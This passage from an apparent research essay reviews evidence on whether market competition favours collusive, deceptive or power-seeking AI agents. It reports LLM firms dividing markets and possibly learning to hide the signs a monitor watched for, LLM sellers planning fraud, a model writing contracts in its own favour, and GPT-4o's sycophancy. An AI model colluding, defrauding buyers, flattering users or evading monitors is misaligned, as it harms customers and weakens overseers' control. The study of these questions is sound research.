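*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rules could stop two firms from dividing a market. Each firm decided how much of two goods to produce, and the researchers counted it as collusion when each specialised in one good more than competition would explain. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of 90 runs without rules, in 44 per cent when the prompt prohibited collusion, and in 6 per cent when software monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

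This favours the neorealist view that norms do little without enforcement. The firms did not simply comply, since 81 of the 90 monitored runs involved at least one sanction. The monitor watched for the same signs of specialisation that the researchers used to score collusion, so firms may partly have learned to avoid showing those signs.

Written instructions worked much better in the pricing experiment. When Keppo and colleagues told patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, their price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, but under the prohibition in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more than before. This may be because lowering a price is an obvious way to obey, while dividing a market can look like ordinary specialisation.

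Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also found that pairing models from different companies didn't reliably reduce collusion. This is compatible with the pricing results, where collusion weakened when sellers had different goals, information or types of algorithm. A market with several brands of language model may therefore offer little protection against collusion if they all have the same instructions.

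Fines work only on agents that are trying to make money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also suggests taking away an offender's tools or limiting its trading partners. Researchers could use these restrictions to measure power-seeking, because evading them would be a much clearer sign of it than overcharging.

### Deposits and the fear of a price war

Reputation deters cheating only while a seller expects to keep trading. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a market in which GPT-4o sellers knew the quality of their goods and buyers didn't. Selling a good product honestly earned $4, while passing off a poor one as good earned $6. When the researchers questioned sellers who faced only public ratings, every seller planned to cheat near the end of trading, though the questions may have prompted those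 plans.

In a second version, sellers could back a claim with an $8 deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. Sellers then earned less by cheating on a guaranteed product than by being honest if buyers challenged more than a quarter of false claims. Fraudulent sales fell from 46 to 14 per run, while sellers' profits rose by about a third. The model and its instructions to make money stayed the same, so this is good evidence that incentives can reduce misconduct.

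Lei and colleagues then introduced messages among the sellers about rising fees, debt or a price war. Deposits almost eliminated fraud under the first two, but when the messages were about a price war, there were 8 fraudulent sales with deposits and 10 without. The platform set all prices, so no seller could undercut another, and any effect came from the sellers' reading about competition. With five runs per condition and large differences between runs, the price-war messages may have had no effect.

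### When rules change what selection favours

In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) compared eight sets of rules in a market of eighteen DeepSeek-V3 traders. The prompt described the traders as self-interested, with no loyalty to anyone. Each made one of three goods, needed the other two, and could take a delivery without sending anything back. After round 50, the researchers began adding programs that always cheated, until these made up 16 of the 34 traders. The table shows the average benefit to an honest trader.

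| Rules | First 50 rounds | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator completes trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Traders can drop partners | 339 | 1,352 |
| Automatic monitoring and fines | 318 | 1,288 |
| No formal rules | 318 | 1,209 |
| Binding contracts | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 852 |
| Traders pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

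The market without formal rules never collapsed, even with nearly half the traders cheating. That counts against the view that anarchy makes cooperation hopeless, though traders could see each partner's past behaviour. The market with punishment did poorly, which Ng and Shen blame on traders who left the punishing to others. But if nobody had punished anyone, that market should have done about as well as the one without rules. It was already far behind before any cheats arrived, so the traders may have been harming each other. Each set of rules had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance. The goods also spoiled by 20 per cent a round, which removed most of the reason to hoard them.

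*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added selection, with more successful models spreading through the population. Six models, all told to maximise their own points, played four games in which a player could score more by cheating. The table shows the average result before and after selection, on a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Rules | Before selection | After selection |
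|---|---|---|
| A single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator can choose moves for players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Selection removed cooperative models from the single game and uncooperative ones from the others. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition always favours ruthless agents. Repeated games had no enforcer but worked nearly as well as contracts after selection, so neorealists could attribute the success of contracts to enforcement, but not that of repeated games. Reputation helped cooperation much less than constructivists would expect, scoring 0.32 at best before selection. The models mostly justified their choices by self-interest, so they had not come to see each other as friends.

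The players in Tewolde and colleagues' experiment also proposed the contracts and voted on them, so they had some influence over the rules. Before selection, a version of Gemini 3 Flash earned an average of 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. Some of Gemini's gains must have come at other players' expense, through payments or cheating. An agent that writes contracts in its own favour is closer to seeking power than one that only cheats, because it changes the rules for everyone else.

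## Evidence from deployed systems

Users, firms and regulators decide which deployed AI systems to keep, copy or withdraw. In the best-documented cases, they have rewarded flattery, warmth, accuracy and high profit margins, and punished visible danger. None of these cases shows competition selecting for power-seeking, though hardly anyone has been able to look for it.

### An update that users liked

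In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the default ChatGPT model for most users, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was rewriting the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

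OpenAI fine-tunes its models with several reward signals, which score each response for qualities such as correctness and safety. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

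Users also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI let a small number of them try it, and they seemed to like it. The company's other tests looked good too, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' response.

Retraining on feedback changed the model, and selection then helped the changed version reach the public. The sycophancy can't have been a response to incentives, because the earlier version behaved differently with the same users when it was restored.

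This is good evidence that feedback can override the values a developer intends, since OpenAI's guidelines discourage sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about competition, because the ratings came from OpenAI's users, who were not choosing between rival companies' models. OpenAI also changed several things at once and didn't describe a version trained without the ratings, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. Sycophancy also isn't power-seeking, although a model that people rely on more may gain influence over them.

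OpenAI reversed the change within days, then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. If it keeps that promise, a version that users like because it flatters them will be less likely to pass the next round of testing.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, describes the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest complaint in a Reddit discussion with OpenAI's staff. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* reports that some users announced they had cancelled their subscriptions. In a statement Willison reproduced the next day, OpenAI promised that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o and that it would watch usage when deciding how long to offer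 old models. OpenAI announced the model's return on 12 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

This was selection by paying customers. OpenAI didn't retrain GPT-4o to win them back, and there is no evidence that the model behaved differently because it faced removal. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

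The same feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users had therefore preserved a trait as well as a model, and the trait remained in ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates how much people liked it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users and no longer made it the default. Shortly before the withdrawal, a podcast host interviewing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned thousands of incoming messages about GPT-4o, according to Fortune (2026).

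GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for an extra six months because people were attached to it, though it was eventually withdrawn. Hendrycks expects a similar advantage for systems so embedded in a company's work that removing them is inconvenient. But being pleasant to talk to was part of GPT-4o's task, and the campaign to keep it came from users. The case would be closer to power-seeking if the model had encouraged users to depend on it beyond anything they asked for.

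### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best field evidence on competing algorithms comes from older software that sets prices and learns from the results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. German stations must disclose their prices, which gives the algorithms data to learn from and lets them monitor rivals.

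No public record showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station adjusted its price, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

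Stations that adopt new software may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having better managers. To allow for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a stand-in for a decision at its headquarters. If headquarters pays for the software, a station is more likely to adopt it, whoever runs the station. The method works only if the brand's decision doesn't affect the station's margins other than through adoption.

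*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark, Ershov et al., 2023) put the average increase in margins at about 15 per cent. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing, and then by almost 40 per cent. An earlier version of the study, a 2020 working paper by Assad, estimated increases of 9 per cent overall and 28 per cent where both of two competing stations had adopted it.

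These increases are in margins, not prices. If a station made 10 cents on a litre that sold for €1.50, a 40 per cent higher margin would add 4 cents, or less than 3 per cent, to the price.

After every petrol station in a market had adopted algorithmic pricing, each was more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. A station then gains little by undercutting its neighbour, because its price is lower only briefly. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms.

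The environment clearly mattered, since similar software raised margins in some markets but not in others. The researchers could see prices but not the programs, so they couldn't tell whether the algorithms had learned to avoid price wars, which would be retraining on competitive feedback, or had always responded to rivals this way, which would be a response to incentives. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If they did, its vendor might have helped coordinate them.

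Selection is less likely to explain the result, because a station that adopted the software alone did not earn a higher margin. Copying the top earner would not have spread the software until neighbouring stations had it too.

Higher margins are not power-seeking, since profit was the software's task and it could only change prices, not tie up the local fuel supply.

The finding may not apply to other markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes the size of the threat elsewhere as disputed. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people chose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. The experiment found only limited evidence that the algorithm helped sellers collude. The researchers suggest treating this result as a lower bound, since firms that expect such software to be profitable would be more eager to adopt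 it.

### What businesses look for

Business customers seem to care more about quality and security than price. In July 2026, Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) surveyed 3,003 American managers about what mattered when deciding whether to keep or change AI platforms. The table shows answers from managers at companies with at least 5,000 employees.

| Factor | Managers who call it very important |
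|---|---|
| Accuracy and quality | 78% |
| Security, privacy and data handling | 75% |
| Legal, risk and compliance requirements | 73% |
| Total cost | 52% |

People may exaggerate how much they care about security, but they also cite it when explaining recent decisions. Among large companies that had changed their AI systems in the past year, 48 per cent gave security or privacy as a major reason and 22 per cent gave lower cost.

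These preferences should count against an agent that leaks its owner's data or invents results. They would do less to protect the owner's rivals, unless the agent's contracts broke the law.

Selection between platforms also seems fairly weak. Over the past year, 44 per cent of the largest companies added a platform and only 5 per cent reduced the number they used, so most new systems joined existing ones. But the survey covers AI platforms in general, and companies may replace individual agents more often.

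*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on 20 case studies and a survey covering 86 systems in use or on trial. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge, and they often gave up capability to keep an agent under control. In 70 per cent of cases, they wrote prompts for an existing model without changing its weights. If that is typical, competition will change agents mostly through their prompts and software, and less often through retraining by the firms that use them.

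Some teams also kept an old model running beside a new one because their prompts and tests depended on its quirks.

### How much authority agents have

In a 2025 survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Nearly all the agents surveyed worked for people rather than other software, so few would have spent their time competing with other agents. The researchers recruited many participants through their own professional networks and conferences on AI agents, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

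Programmers have since given their agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97 per cent of the actions it asked permission for, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In August 2026, Anthropic began making an automated check, rather than user approval, the default on most of its plans. In a test using the same dangerous commands for both methods, 13.6 per cent of 1,053 paid testers caught the command they were shown, while the automated check blocked 89 per cent. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the results.

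Users also give the agent more authority as they gain experience. New users let it run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an account of an earlier Anthropic study. Part of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it. Anthropic also reports that teams using the automated check submit about 25 per cent more code changes, which gives their competitors a reason to adopt it too, as in the delegation race between the six retailers.

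Personal agents have less freedom with money. OpenAI's Dots, which can take on continuing responsibilities for their users, are now on by default for its largest business customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can sign in to websites. But OpenAI's *Примітки до релізу* (2026) states that before a Dot pays through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, the user must review the merchant, items and total, and authorise the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

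Deployed agents sometimes seek access that nobody assigned to them, but the published incidents don't show how common this is or whether competition makes it more common.

### Laws and withdrawals

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles used its power over driving permits to bar Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly entered construction zones on freeways, and a widely shared video showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

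Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, including three outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so one state's decision affected the whole fleet. The decision withdrew a service but left Waymo with its software, which it can correct and put back on freeways. Cruise, a rival, had already lost its permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with permits to test cars with a human driver, down from a peak of 58, though some may have left because they ran out of money.

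Waymo needs a permit to operate, so the regulator could act before it had proved how often the cars would cause accidents. Purchasing agents generally need no such permit. The new state AI laws apply to the large companies that develop the most capable models, and rely mainly on disclosure. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

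New York's fines for a first violation reach $1 million, but the law covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. Customers who read the incident reports may put more pressure on these developers than the fines do. Neither the fines nor the reports would necessarily affect a small vendor that sells a purchasing agent made by writing a prompt for someone else's model.

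### The limits of market evidence

Companies disclose too little for outsiders to measure selection on power-seeking. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no public information for 135 of 240 entries about safety. Only four agents had safety evaluations separate from those of the underlying model. Nearly all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they differed mostly in prompts and software, which companies tend to keep private.

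Deployed systems have also gone through few generations. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Suppose that 1 per cent of agents sought power at the start of such a year and had an advantage of 5 per cent in each of five rounds of replacement. If nobody removed these agents, their share would reach only 1.27 per cent. An auditor would need to examine about 24,000 agents at the start and another 24,000 at the end to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Prompts can go through many more generations in a year, but nobody outside the companies can track those changes.

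Real markets also lack a control group. Almost every commercial agent has rivals, and firms often change an agent's prompts and permissions when they adopt a new model. The German study came closest to a controlled comparison because some stations had no local competitor. An online marketplace could run a better test by showing a ranking of agents by earnings only to customers in randomly chosen regions. If only the agents in those regions then took more than their tasks needed, competition would be the likely cause.
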